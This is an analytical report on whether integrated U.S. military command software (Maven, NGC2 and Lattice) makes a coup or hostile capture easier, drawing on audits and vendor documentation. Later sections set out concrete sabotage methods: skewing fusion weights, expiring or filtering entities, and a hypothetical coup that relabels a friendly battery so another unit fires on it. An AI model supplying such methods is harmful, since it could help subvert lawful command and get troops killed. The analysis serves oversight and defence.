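# Software-defined battle networks and the risk of capture from a single point

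## What a software-defined battle network is and what capturing one would mean

A battle network is the set of sensors, communications, software and weapons that an armed force uses together to find and attack targets. In older networks the parts were separate machines in separate offices, and people carried information from one to the next. The United States military is now joining the parts in common software, so that one system can hold a satellite image, the position of a rocket launcher and a commander's approval. A network built this way is usually called "software-defined".

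The aim is speed, but a small group might be able to take over a system that reaches many of a state's sensors and weapons and, through it, control the armed force. Capture here means gaining the practical ability to direct the forces and sensors on a network, or to decide who else can direct them. A single point of capture is one account, office, software component or supplier that gives whoever controls it the means to capture all or most of the network.

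### One strike, done two ways

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which retells a Bloomberg report, describes a practice run in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Moments later, soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters in North Carolina, studied the same images in their command post and confirmed the choice. The system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher.

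With separate systems, an analyst spots the same tank on one screen and works out where it is. The artillery's computer can't read the analyst's file, so somebody copies the coordinates across. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes this as "swivel chair" work, in which data reaches an operations center on several displays and analysts type it into another system. The work is harder if an Air Force plane saw the tank and an Army launcher has to hit it. The U.S. Army's *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* describes soldiers and airmen watching a multitude of chat windows and then moving the data over by hand. After that, somebody asks for permission to fire, somebody matches a munition to the target, a commander approves, the crew fires, and an analyst checks the imagery to see whether the rocket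 hit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that a strike used to run through "eight or nine systems" and take hours, according to a press report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

With common software, the chain runs on one screen. An algorithm marks the tank, and everyone on the corps staff sees the detection in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* summarizes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a user selects the target, compares nearby weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect on a surveillance feed. The software also sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval. At an Army exercise in 2025, AI models did the damage check too, confirming an artillery hit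 by comparing images from before and after the strike, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), which reads like a supplier's account.

People still decide at several of these steps, but few are now needed to pass information between them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the corps could match the best targeting cell of the Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the Iraq cell had drawn on more than 2,000. Probasco offers this as a measure of efficiency, and the new figure comes from a development program that stood to benefit from good results. The reduction also matters for capture, because everyone who copied a coordinate could also have noticed that the target was wrong and stopped. They were a weak constitutional safeguard,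 though, and it is hard to know how often they would have stopped a wrong target.

### CJADC2, Maven, Lattice and NGC2

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the Pentagon's concept for linking the sensors and weapons of all the services and of allies. GAO stresses that it isn't a system, so nobody builds or owns it as a product. A team from the Joint Staff and Stanley's office coordinates it, while the Air Force, Army and Navy each run their own effort. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) illustrates the concept with an imagined strike: an aircraft identifies a threat, the data goes automatically to the commander of a carrier group, and the commander orders ships to attack. Officials once promised to connect "every sensor" to "every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see that goal as unrealistic. A requirements document of October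 2024 instead lists twelve functions. They cover permission to act as well as information, since one is to "manage authorities such as rules of engagement", the rules about what actions forces may take.

The Maven Smart System, built by the American data-analysis company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have AI pick out objects in surveillance imagery. It is government-owned and contractor-operated, and its data belongs to the Defense Department, according to a Marine Corps message relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data, and it manages targets from detection to strike. The Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, use it. Stanley has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older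 systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after a war with Iran had begun, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Those figures come from a Pentagon official who was promoting the system, and they don't show how many users can do more than view information.

Lattice, owned by the defense company and drone maker Anduril, combines sensor data and assigns tasks to connected machines. Its networking part, Lattice Mesh, lets machines pass data directly to one another, so a unit can keep sharing information without a central hub. The Army's 4th Infantry Division has been the main test user. The division used Lattice in a howitzer strike in September 2025 and connected a Q-53 radar, which locates enemy artillery, at the next exercise.

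Lattice underlies Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's replacement for its separate fires, logistics and airspace systems. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport (which carries the data), infrastructure, data and applications. The common data layer is the shared store and exchange format that lets all the applications read and write the same information. Anduril leads work on that layer and has built it with Palantir and two smaller firms, Raft and Striveworks, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The Army picked Anduril over Lockheed Martin in June 2026 and then gave it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, as Lawrence reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over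 five years* (2026). The first new user is I Corps, the Army headquarters focused on the Pacific. Nine companies share a further $93.6 million to write applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

### What "software-defined" means

In a software-defined network, people can change code or permissions to alter functions that used to be fixed in hardware or handled by a separate office.

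Artillery is a good example because the gun hardly changes. For decades soldiers worked out firing data with charts and protractors. In the 1990s the Army moved the job to a dedicated system called AFATDS, which was slow to set up and hard to connect to other systems. In 2025 the 4th Infantry Division tried an application that runs on Lattice Mesh. *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*, a Defence Industry Europe article that relays Anduril's account, reports that crews were digitally ready in under 30 seconds. An update to that application can change how a battery receives its missions without any modification to the howitzer.

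Office work is also moving into software. A person at a chat window used to turn Air Force messages into Army ones, and the Army has tested a program that does this from machine to machine. Software settings can also control who may see a target. Probasco describes how Maven restricts data and adapts each user's screen by role and clearance, which helped NATO members join an American exercise in 2023. If a commander wants to cut the lawyers out of targeting and the work is divided among separate offices, he has to give an order that many people will hear about, and probably have an argument. If the offices share common software, editing a workflow might be enough.

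These edits can be made quickly. Officials of the XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that they developed 62 software updates in ten months during one deployment. The designers want this ability because it lets soldiers fix a poor algorithm in the middle of an operation. It would also let someone who captured the network change who makes decisions.

### Spying, denial, deception and capture

"Hacking the network" can mean several quite different things. With the tank and the launcher, they look like this:

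- Spying is reading the network without changing it. The attacker learns that the corps has found the tank.
- Denial is stopping the network from working, without gaining the ability to direct it. The attacker jams the link and the launcher never gets its message.
- Deception is feeding the network false information so that its rightful users misdirect it. The attacker makes a bus look like the tank, and the real commander approves the strike.
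- Capture is directing the network, or choosing who does. The attacker picks the target, and the launcher receives a valid order.

Deception and capture overlap, since anyone who controls everything a commander sees can strongly influence his decisions. But a deceived commander can still refuse to approve an action, and if he discovers the deception, he can turn his forces on the deceiver. After a capture, his forces may act whether or not he approves.

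Military engineers worry a great deal about denial, for obvious reasons. NGC2 can use private 5G, satellites or ground links, according to EIN Presswire's *Army leaders*, which carries an Army release. In May 2026 Anduril ran it on more than 160 field computers under simulated cyber and electronic attack. None of this tells us much about capture. Imagine a division with 160 such computers, each able to pass data to its neighbors. An enemy destroys thirty and jams the satellites, and the other 130 carry on. Now imagine that all 160 accept the same list of people who may approve a strike, and that one office can edit the list. Somebody with that office's password puts in his own names. He breaks nothing. The new list spreads to every machine, and the spare links that protect the division from jamming help it on its way. (The single list is an assumption. Nothing public shows that NGC2 works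 like this.)

A network can also be easy to disable but hard to capture. For example, an enemy can easily silence a command post that has only one radio, but gains little by seizing the radio if the gun crews obey only a voice they know.

### Three possible captors

A person with lawful authority, such as a president, a defense minister or a senior commander, can misuse that authority without breaking into the network. Identity checks won't stop him, because he is who he claims to be. The people between him and the weapons might refuse an unlawful order, and software helps him to the extent that it lets him do without them or choose their replacements.

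Administrators and suppliers have technical access but no right to command. For Maven, they include engineers at Palantir, the contractor that operates the system, and the officials who run it for the government. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven's administration and oversight move from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a single program office under the chief digital and AI officer, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. He gave a different part of the Pentagon, the research and engineering office, the role of authorizing official, who accepts a system's security risks and lets it operate.

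An outside intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service, starts with no authority or access. It has to steal or plant what the others already have, then keep it after the defenders notice.

Different ways of capturing a battle network may depend on one another. A minister who wants to shut a dissenting headquarters out of the system needs an administrator to do it, and an intruder may do best by stealing an administrator's password. The defenses can also conflict, since letting the minister dismiss any administrator at once makes the state safer from rogue administrators but more exposed to a rogue minister.

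### The claim and the counter-claim

The claim is that common software makes capture easier because fewer people have to go along with it. Taking over an armed force has usually meant winning over or sidelining many people in separate organizations, each with its own equipment and habits. If those organizations share one system of permissions, a change in one place can reach them all. A cell of 20 has fewer people who might refuse than a staff of 2,000. They also have less time to refuse. A 2026 summary by CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the Iran war, on AI tools that turn hours or days of work into seconds. In theories of AI-enabled coups, machines replace the soldiers themselves, but the claim doesn't depend on that. It requires only that people trust what arrives through the normal channel, and so obey whoever has captured it.

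Backing out of such a network may also be hard. Officials from several organizations told GAO that they feared dependence on a single software supplier. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the "platform of platforms", that "would lock them in for a decade".

The first argument in the counter-claim is that there is no single network to capture. GAO listed separate data systems at eight combatant commands, in addition to the services' own systems and a separate nuclear command system, and found that the organizations worked largely in isolation. Many companies supply the parts, and Anduril, which has commercial reasons to say so, says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's system. Much of what commanders need never reaches the network. CSET found that units keep much of the data in their own PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets,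 and Lawrence notes that soldiers at the Army's big test in July 2026 were struggling with new drones that had no connection to NGC2. Crews also have to load and fire the weapons, and Cooper says humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot.

A bolder version of the counter-claim is that common software makes capture harder. A chat message or phone call proves little about the identity of the sender or caller, so a plotter in the swivel-chair system might get far by sounding confident and using the right jargon. Zero trust, a security design that checks every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, could stop him at the first step. Software can also record each approval, so that an abuse leaves evidence. The old staff of 2,000 was a weaker safeguard than its size suggests, because most of its members saw only a fragment of the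 work and had no way to judge the whole.

What a captor could do depends largely on whether the software carries orders or only information. The former official told DefenseScoop that a platform for awareness and a platform for command are "two fundamentally different things". If Maven only shows commanders a picture of the battlefield, a captor would gain an excellent tool for spying and deception but would still need another way to issue orders. In the demonstrations CSIS describes, the user orders the strike from the same screen, which suggests a platform for command. The Pentagon declined to comment on whether Maven would become the centerpiece of CJADC2.

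## How far command has been joined in common software

One account or office can capture a battle network only if most of the network depends on it. In the spring of 2025, very little American command software depended on any single point. Since then, the Pentagon has put more than 100,000 people on Maven, and the Army has picked one company to lead the data layer of its new command system. The Air Force, the Navy and the nuclear forces still have their own systems.

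Military services can join their systems more or less tightly. Suppose the Army and the Air Force each keep a list of enemy rocket launchers. They might send each other copies through a program that translates between their formats, merge the lists into one that both can read and edit, or also share accounts, so that the same administrators decide who can see the list and who can order a strike. If the services only exchange copies, an intruder in the Army's system could send the Air Force bad data, but an airman might question it. If they share one list, the intruder could change what both services see. If they also share accounts, he could give himself the right to approve strikes for both. Officials have published a fair amount about shared data but very little about shared accounts.

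### What GAO found in 2025

GAO audited CJADC2 from December 2022 to April 2025, reading classified and unclassified plans and meeting officials from the Joint Staff, the services and all 11 combatant commands. The effort was by then about six years old, and the Pentagon had requested over $1.4 billion for it in a single year. GAO found that the services and other parts of the department had each pursued "their own independent data integration capabilities". The department had no common framework to guide their spending or measure progress. GAO warned that without clear direction they would continue "largely in isolation" and would achieve CJADC2 slowly, "if at all".

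The coordinating team had written a strategy, an implementation plan, an architecture, campaign plans and other documents. But Air Force officials and some officials at the combatant commands told GAO that these documents hadn't changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several commands couldn't explain how their own projects fitted the concept.

Each command had built the software it needed. Indo-Pacific Command has the Joint Fires Network, a prototype that gives planners a shared picture of targets and lets them plan strikes across services. European Command has an environment for sharing data with allies, and Transportation Command has a logistics dashboard. A captor would gain far more from the Joint Fires Network than from the dashboard, so counting separate systems overstates how many obstacles a captor would face.

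Some barriers between systems were technical, such as contractors' proprietary interfaces, and others came from law and habit. The services can classify data as secret, but that doesn't give them authority to move it to another classification level. Intelligence agencies often don't share their data with the wider department. If Australia and Japan haven't agreed to share data with each other, the United States can't put both in the same environment, even if it has agreements with each.

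The Pentagon's digital and AI office had also lowered its ambitions. In 2023 it began work on a data integration layer to connect the department's data sources. Under new leadership, it later described the layer as a computing environment that links data held in many separate systems. Its officials told GAO there would be no single repository or integration layer "of any kind across DOD".

GAO recommended a framework to guide investment, a way to share lessons from experiments, and an effort to identify and remove the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed partly with the framework, which it thought an existing review process could largely provide, and fully with the other two. All three would bring the systems closer together. GAO was auditing progress toward a goal the Pentagon had set and didn't consider whether the obstacles might be useful.

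### Why fragmentation may protect against capture

Keeping these systems separate could hinder a coup, although nobody separated them for that purpose. Suppose an officer wants to control eight commands' targeting systems, each with its own administrators and passwords. If he has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each system, and capturing one doesn't help him capture the next, his chance of capturing all eight is one in 100 million. If the Pentagon merges the eight into one system that is as hard to capture as any one of them, his chance is one in ten.

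Separate systems also leave people who can contradict someone trying to control an armed force. If he puts a false order into the Pacific system, officers in Europe still have a picture of events that he hasn't touched and a working way to talk to one another. He has to worry about everyone who could organize against him, and they could do so on any system he fails to capture.

This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that success with one system doesn't help with the next. Eight systems could share a contractor, a login service or a team of engineers, and then one theft might open several. Since nobody designed the separation, probably nobody is responsible for checking that it's real. The separation can also disappear through sensible improvements that are unlikely to raise constitutional objections. In one experiment, the digital office joined two large data systems so that planners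 could see right away whether supplies would support a plan, and some of the commands now use the result.

Fragmentation also helps a captor who doesn't need every system. At the same one-in-ten odds for each system, he has a 57 percent chance of capturing at least one of the eight. A foreign intelligence service that wants to sabotage a war might need only one. So might a plotter at home, if that system directs troops near the capital. Small systems may also be easier to capture if they have fewer security staff.

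A president or defense secretary can bypass much of this protection, because every command already answers to him and he can send them all the same unlawful order. But with separate systems, the order has to go to many staffs, each with lawyers and commanders who might object or leak it. With common permissions, he might need only a few administrators to comply.

Whatever protection fragmentation provides, it also makes forces less effective, and commanders see this every day. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing methods from one of the experiments. Few commanders would give that up for an unintended and untested safeguard, so it would be unwise to count on the fragmentation lasting.

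### The Feinberg memo

In the March 9, 2026, memo that contained his order on Maven's administration, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg also told the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record. That status brings a dedicated line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that it is "as permanent a position as a program can get". Probasco, who wrote the CSET study, thought the main purpose was to get the services to take on training and maintenance. She also said Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure.

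Feinberg also gathered responsibilities that several offices had shared since about 2022. The chief digital and AI officer administers Maven, and the research and engineering office authorizes its security. Since August 2025, the chief digital and AI officer has reported to the head of research and engineering, Under Secretary Emil Michael, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The people who run Maven and the people who accept its security risks therefore both answer to him, although on paper the second office could act as a check on the first.

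The old arrangement wasn't obviously safer on this point, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had held both roles. The difference is how much else Michael now oversees. His organization led the prototyping of the Joint Fires Network. Feinberg also asked him to write a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" and to consider in it whether one manager should "oversee, rationalize, and accelerate" the work across the department, and whether that manager's office should house Maven permanently.

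A single manager would be a big change from the isolation GAO described, because someone would finally be responsible for ending it. The former senior defense official who worried about Palantir becoming the "platform of platforms" liked the idea of a manager, who could set priorities and answer for the results. Congress would know whom to question, but a president who wanted to misuse the network would also know which post to fill with a loyalist. The manager would control budgets and designs rather than direct forces, but might well choose the people who decide how accounts work.

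Feinberg set almost two dozen tasks to be finished by the end of September 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. One was to move all Maven contracts to an existing Army purchasing agreement. He allowed the research and engineering office to change the timelines if a task would hurt delivery to the troops. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left "a lot of flaws" in security, though he didn't name any.

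By November 24, 2026, almost two months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed that the transition was complete. There was also no public sign that it had approved the acceleration plan or appointed a single manager. Under the memo, the digital office's program office leads Maven until the plan is approved. Maven was still under that office in late November, so the plan may have been pending, or it may have been approved without moving Maven.

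The office had a new name by then, the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that spokespeople would not say who was running Maven. An anonymous source told her that the program director, Army Col. Molly Solsbury, no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The office's website had dropped every position except the top two. This may be ordinary disorder from a reorganization, but outsiders might take a while to notice if someone put a loyalist in charge of Maven.

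### How widely the military uses Maven

The first Maven contract with Palantir, in May 2024, was worth $480 million and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Harper reports that by September 2026 James Mazol, Michael's deputy, was saying the department was sending Maven to "all the commands" and to the National Guard Bureau.

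Stanley claims that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, but public accounts don't establish whether the old systems are still running and in use. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes them as systems the military used to analyze data. At his public demonstration in March, Stanley spoke of fusing eight or nine systems "into a single visualization tool", and the originals could easily keep running underneath such a tool. If they do, and someone still looks at them, a false picture in Maven will eventually conflict with a true one elsewhere. If the military has switched them off, or no one can log in to them any more, they can't provide that check.

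ExecutiveGov reports that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, and Stanley wants to connect supply workflows back to procurement. This could matter for capture as much as targeting does, because a captor who can redirect fuel and ammunition might stop a dissenting division without having to persuade anyone to attack it.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in opening Maven to a whole service. Its old license covered only selected commands, and only on SIPRNet, a military network for secret information. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new agreement, dated October 1, 2026, lets every command, including the reserves, use the software on any network where its people have authorized access. The license lets people get accounts, but many may never do so. Some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a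 training summit in August.

The Marines also now use a Maven application, instead of a manual process, to file situation reports, which tell a headquarters what is happening in its units. A headquarters that relies on the application will learn about its own units and the enemy through the same software. Someone who controlled that software could hide a rebellious unit's movements or report a rebellion that wasn't happening.

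Two of Maven's other customers are relevant to the use of force inside the United States. Northern Command, whose mission includes homeland defense, told DefenseScoop that it wanted to "accelerate and broaden" its use of Maven. The National Guard Bureau helps administer troops whom governors and presidents can call out within the country. An attempt to seize power would depend much more on forces at home than on headquarters in the Middle East. But neither Mazol nor Northern Command said that domestic units receive orders through Maven, and a command can use the software heavily without depending on it. Transportation Command, for instance, calls it one of several tools.

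### The Army goes from two data layers to one

Maven has spread mainly across headquarters, while NGC2 is meant to reach down through the Army's divisions to its vehicles and soldiers. The Army developed two versions of NGC2 for nearly a year, and by August 2025 it had signed agreements with Anduril and Lockheed Martin. The 4th Infantry Division tested Anduril's software with new equipment at all four layers of the system, while the 25th Infantry Division tested Lockheed's on older hardware from an interim upgrade.

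Army officials gave sensible reasons for having two suppliers. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), they said it encouraged innovation and let the Army revisit its choices. They wanted all units to have the same data capabilities, even if some picked different software. Nobody seems to have mentioned that the arrangement also limited the damage from sabotage, since a person who planted a flaw in Anduril's data layer would have gained nothing in the division that used Lockheed's.

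The Army gave up that benefit in June 2026, when it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer. The first part of the resulting contract is worth $162.8 million and covers extending the layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions, according to Anduril. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the basic layers of NGC2. Lawrence describes the corps as the first unit to replace an older network with the new one through a consolidated fielding process.

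Anduril answers the charge of concentration by saying that many companies can build on the layer. The nine application companies support this claim, and they should make it easier for the Army to replace a bad supplier of planning software, for example. They do less to prevent capture because, as Ceder reports, all of their applications will run on the one foundation that Anduril and its partners built. If somebody corrupts the shared data, all nine applications will display the corrupted data.

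Each division might still run its own copy of a common data layer, with its own accounts, and refuse outside changes unless its own staff approved them. An intruder would then have to break into the divisions one at a time, although a flaw in the common design would make each break-in easier. The Army hasn't said publicly how independent the copies will be, which will greatly affect how far an intruder could get.

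The Army has consolidated its program offices as well as its software. Many separate offices used to buy the parts of its battlefield networks, but in October 2025 the Army reorganized them under one executive office and gave each of the four layers a single program manager. One manager is now responsible for the data layer in every unit that gets it.

Most units don't have NGC2 yet. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032. In its August 2026 review, GAO found that the Army had no schedule naming which units would receive NGC2 after fiscal year 2027 and no lifetime cost estimate for the whole effort. GAO recommended a detailed schedule and a lifetime cost estimate, and the Pentagon agreed to both. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division costs over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps,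 and officials expect armored divisions to be more expensive.

Limited funding could therefore leave the Army only partly connected for years, with old and new networks side by side. It probably won't stop the data layer from spreading, because the data layer is a small part of the cost. The Army requested roughly $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, including $1.7 billion for transport, $1.2 billion for infrastructure and $140 million, or about 4 percent, for the data layer. If Congress cuts the budget, the Army could buy fewer radios and still put every headquarters on the same data.

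### What stays separate

The Air Force and Space Force have their own Battle Network of more than 50 programs of record under one acquisition office, which Brig. Gen. Joshua Williams was due to take over in August 2026, according to DVIDS's *Williams selected to lead DAF PAE C3BM* (2026). The office is meant to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers, so the Air Force is concentrating its command systems separately from the Army.

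*Overmatch's New PM Brings a Fast-Follower Approach to C2* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that Col. Craig Clarkson took over the Navy's Project Overmatch in June 2026 after working on Project Dynamis. Dynamis, a Marine Corps command-and-control program, delivers Maven to major commands, according to Executive Gov's *Justin Fanelli Details IT Modernization, Tech Pilot Strategy* (2026). Clarkson's move suggests that people and ideas cross between the programs more easily than the organization chart implies, though it doesn't show that the Navy will merge Overmatch with Maven.

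Missile defense has its own command system, and the nuclear forces have another that connects them to the president. The intelligence agencies run their own data efforts. Even the office in charge of Maven supports a separate system, the War Data Platform, for which the Pentagon gave Accenture an $821 million order in July 2026.

None of these systems would give someone who captured it control of the whole American military. The two largest concentrations of command, Maven and NGC2, have different program offices and lead companies, although Palantir works on both. Someone who captured NGC2 today would reach a few Army formations and no warships.

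Maven is the harder case because the combatant commands that use it direct forces from every service. A false order could start in Maven at one of those headquarters and pass to an Air Force unit whose own system is secure. The separation between the services helps only if someone at the receiving end checks the order or the receiving system can reject it. Officials haven't publicly explained how that handover works.

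The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| System | Users | Forces covered | Degree of integration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJADC2 | None, as it is a concept | All services, with allies | No single data repository planned as of 2025; proposal for one manager pending or undisclosed | GAO; DefenseScoop |
| Maven Smart System | Over 100,000 | Combatant commands, Joint Staff, all Marine Corps commands; spreading to the National Guard Bureau | Many data feeds on one screen, under one program office; unclear how many older systems still run | Harper; Terrill |
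| NGC2 | No public count | 4th Infantry Division and part of the 25th; I Corps and III Armored Corps now receiving it | One common data layer under many companies' applications; independence of each unit's copy unknown | GAO; Lawrence |
| Air Force Battle Network | No public count | Air Force and Space Force | More than 50 programs under one office | DVIDS |
| Project Overmatch | No public count | Navy | Separate program with its own manager | Lyons-Burt |
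| Joint Fires Network | No public count | Forces under Indo-Pacific Command | Shared targeting picture across services within one command | GAO |
| Nuclear Command and Control System | No public count | Nuclear forces | Separate system linking the president to the forces | GAO |

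## The shared picture: how data is fused and what control of it gives

In each of these systems, commanders and software work from a shared map of the battlefield, which soldiers call the common operational picture. Software builds the map by combining reports from many sensors, a process called fusion. Someone who controlled the fusion could influence where forces go and what they shoot at without giving any orders, because honest commanders act on what the map shows.

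### From three reports to one symbol

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is driving along a road. A radar picks up a moving object. A drone films it, and an image detector (an AI model that finds objects in pictures) marks it as a launcher. A scout sees it and types a report.

The radar sends numbers, the drone sends video and the scout sends a sentence, so software first converts all three to a common format. Raft, one of Anduril's partners, supplies the conversion tools in NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). A mistake at this step is hard to spot. If a converter shifts every position from one radar by 300 meters, all the applications that use that radar will be wrong by the same amount, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

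Next, the software decides which reports describe the same object, a step engineers call correlation. *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms* (Thomas and Turpen, 2013) explains that this must happen before the software can combine anything. Suppose the radar and the drone give positions 100 meters apart. If each has a typical error of 50 meters, the typical error in the gap between them is √(50² + 50²), or about 71 meters, so both reports could easily describe one launcher. If each is accurate to 10 meters, the typical error in the gap is about 14 meters, and there are almost certainly two vehicles. The software can also compare speed, heading and type, but in a crowd of vehicles several pairings may look plausible.

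Thomas and Turpen point out that the software often receives only each sensor's finished track, without the measurements behind it, so it can't recheck the sensor's work. People can't recheck much of it either, because of the volume. In a 2021 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Design Methodologies for 21st Century Entity Correlation*, Watson expected the next generation of correlation tools to process millions of objects a day.

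The software then combines the matched reports. A standard method weights each report in proportion to one over its error squared, so more accurate reports count for more. Two reports with 50-meter errors produce a combined position with an error of about 35 meters, but only if the errors are unrelated. If the second report is a copy of the first, the screen will still show 35 meters when the real error is 50. The weights also give a saboteur a hard-to-notice way to make the software nearly ignore a sensor. If two sensors are both listed as accurate to 10 meters, each gets half the weight. If he changes one listed accuracy to 100 meters, that sensor's share drops to about 1 percent.

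Finally, the system assigns the object an identity (friendly or hostile, truck or launcher) and a level of confidence. A map application draws it, a planning tool compares weapons that could hit it, and a language model might mention it in a summary. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants a "golden thread" that runs from sensor data to decisions, according to ExecutiveGov. If he gets it, an error near the start could affect every later step.

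### How Lattice and Palantir's software describe the world

Anduril publishes technical documentation on Lattice for outside developers, although military installations may work differently. Lattice stores each item in its picture as an "entity", and the *Entities overview* sorts entities into three main groups. Assets are machines and units under friendly control, tracks are other things that sensors have detected, and geo-entities are points and shapes on the map.

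An entity is a record made up of optional fields. The fields listed in Anduril's *Entity* include position, an ellipse showing the position's uncertainty, a track quality score from 0 to 15, and a "disposition", which can be friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspicious, hostile or unknown. When several records describe the same object, one of them represents the rest. A person can join or separate records, and that decision takes precedence over a program's.

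Lattice also stores tasks, which are actions that an operator can assign to a machine, a group or a person. Anduril's *Tasks overview* says each task must record who created it and who last updated it. Software can use entities and tasks together with little human effort. Anduril's sample auto-reconnaissance app for developers demonstrates this with a simulated asset and a track.

Palantir hasn't published Maven's data model. The closest public guide to it is probably the documentation for Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, which is part of NGC2's data layer. Foundry describes an organization through objects, properties, links and actions, according to Palantir's *Core concepts*. In a military version, a launcher would be an object, its location would be a property, and a link would connect it to its brigade. An action is a permitted way to change these things, such as nominating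 the launcher as a target.

Palantir's *Object edits and materializations* explains that Foundry's users can change properties, add or remove links, and create or delete objects through actions, which other programs can also trigger. An organization can attach conditions to these actions. In an example from Palantir's *Action types*, only authorized staff such as human resources can change an employee's role, and the software notifies both the old manager and the new one. Maven could apply a similar rule to targets, so that a unit's commander would get a message whenever someone relabeled the unit, but the Pentagon hasn't said whether it does.

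### Directing force without giving an order

A captor can add an object to the map. A false enemy column on one road might draw a brigade away from the capital. He could also add or redraw a shape. Lattice has engagement zones, where forces may engage something that enters, keep-out zones for autonomous vehicles, and "ditch zones", where a machine is supposed to nose-dive when its assignment ends. Moving one of these zones might redirect drones without anyone sending them a task, although this depends on how each drone treats the zones.

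Someone who controls the shared picture can remove an object from it. Most Lattice entities have an expiry time less than 30 days ahead, and Lattice deletes them when it passes. Some users can change that time and so make an object disappear early. The service that runs the map keeps no history, so an officer who looks a minute later may find no sign that the object was ever there, although it may reappear if the sensor keeps reporting it. An administrator can also filter which entities reach which computers, so one headquarters could lose sight of an object that all the others still see.

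Someone who controls how data is fused can delay a report. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometers an hour covers about 13 kilometers in 20 minutes, so a warning that arrives 20 minutes late may be useless. Deliberate delay is also hard to prove, since a bad radio link has the same effect.

Someone who controls the shared picture can relabel an object. Anduril's *Override entity components* describes a feature that lets users change certain fields on an entity that someone else's sensor produced. It has legitimate uses, such as when an operator studies an unknown track, follows procedure and marks it suspicious. Lattice then sends the new value to every computer in the mesh network, and each one applies it over the sensor's own value at every update. If two people change the same field at once, Lattice keeps the last change. Users can override disposition, nationality and vehicle type, but Anduril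 doesn't list position as overridable, so someone with this permission can change an object's reported identity more easily than its reported position.

A single false symbol is only deception, but someone who controlled the whole picture for days would come close to capture, since he would in practice be choosing the targets. He could still get only the attacks that commanders would order against real objects of the kind shown. For example, putting a hostile symbol on a parliament building probably wouldn't be enough to get rockets fired at it.

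### A friendly battery becomes an enemy launcher

In a hypothetical coup, the captain of an artillery battery refuses to take part. The battery's vehicles report their own positions, so Lattice has a record that marks the battery as friendly. A drone from another unit films the vehicles, and the software correctly joins the drone's track to that record. At division headquarters, one of the coup plotters has an account that can edit tracks, and his accomplice is an administrator.

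The plotter separates the drone's track from the battery's record. Because a person made this change, the automatic correlator can't reverse it. He then marks the track hostile and changes the vehicle type to an enemy rocket launcher. The hostile symbol is now on top of a friendly one, which would look odd, so the administrator filters the friendly record out of the data that a second artillery unit receives. Officers in the second unit see an enemy launcher, backed by a real drone detection. They follow their procedures, get approval and fire, all on orders from people authorized to give them and without any order from the plotter.

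These independent checks could catch him:

- The drone's video. An override doesn't alter the data at its source, so an analyst who opens the video may recognize friendly vehicles. He may not if the image is poor or if both sides use similar equipment.
- A separate position report. The battery may also report its location by voice radio or through an older tracking system, which helps if someone compares that report with the map.
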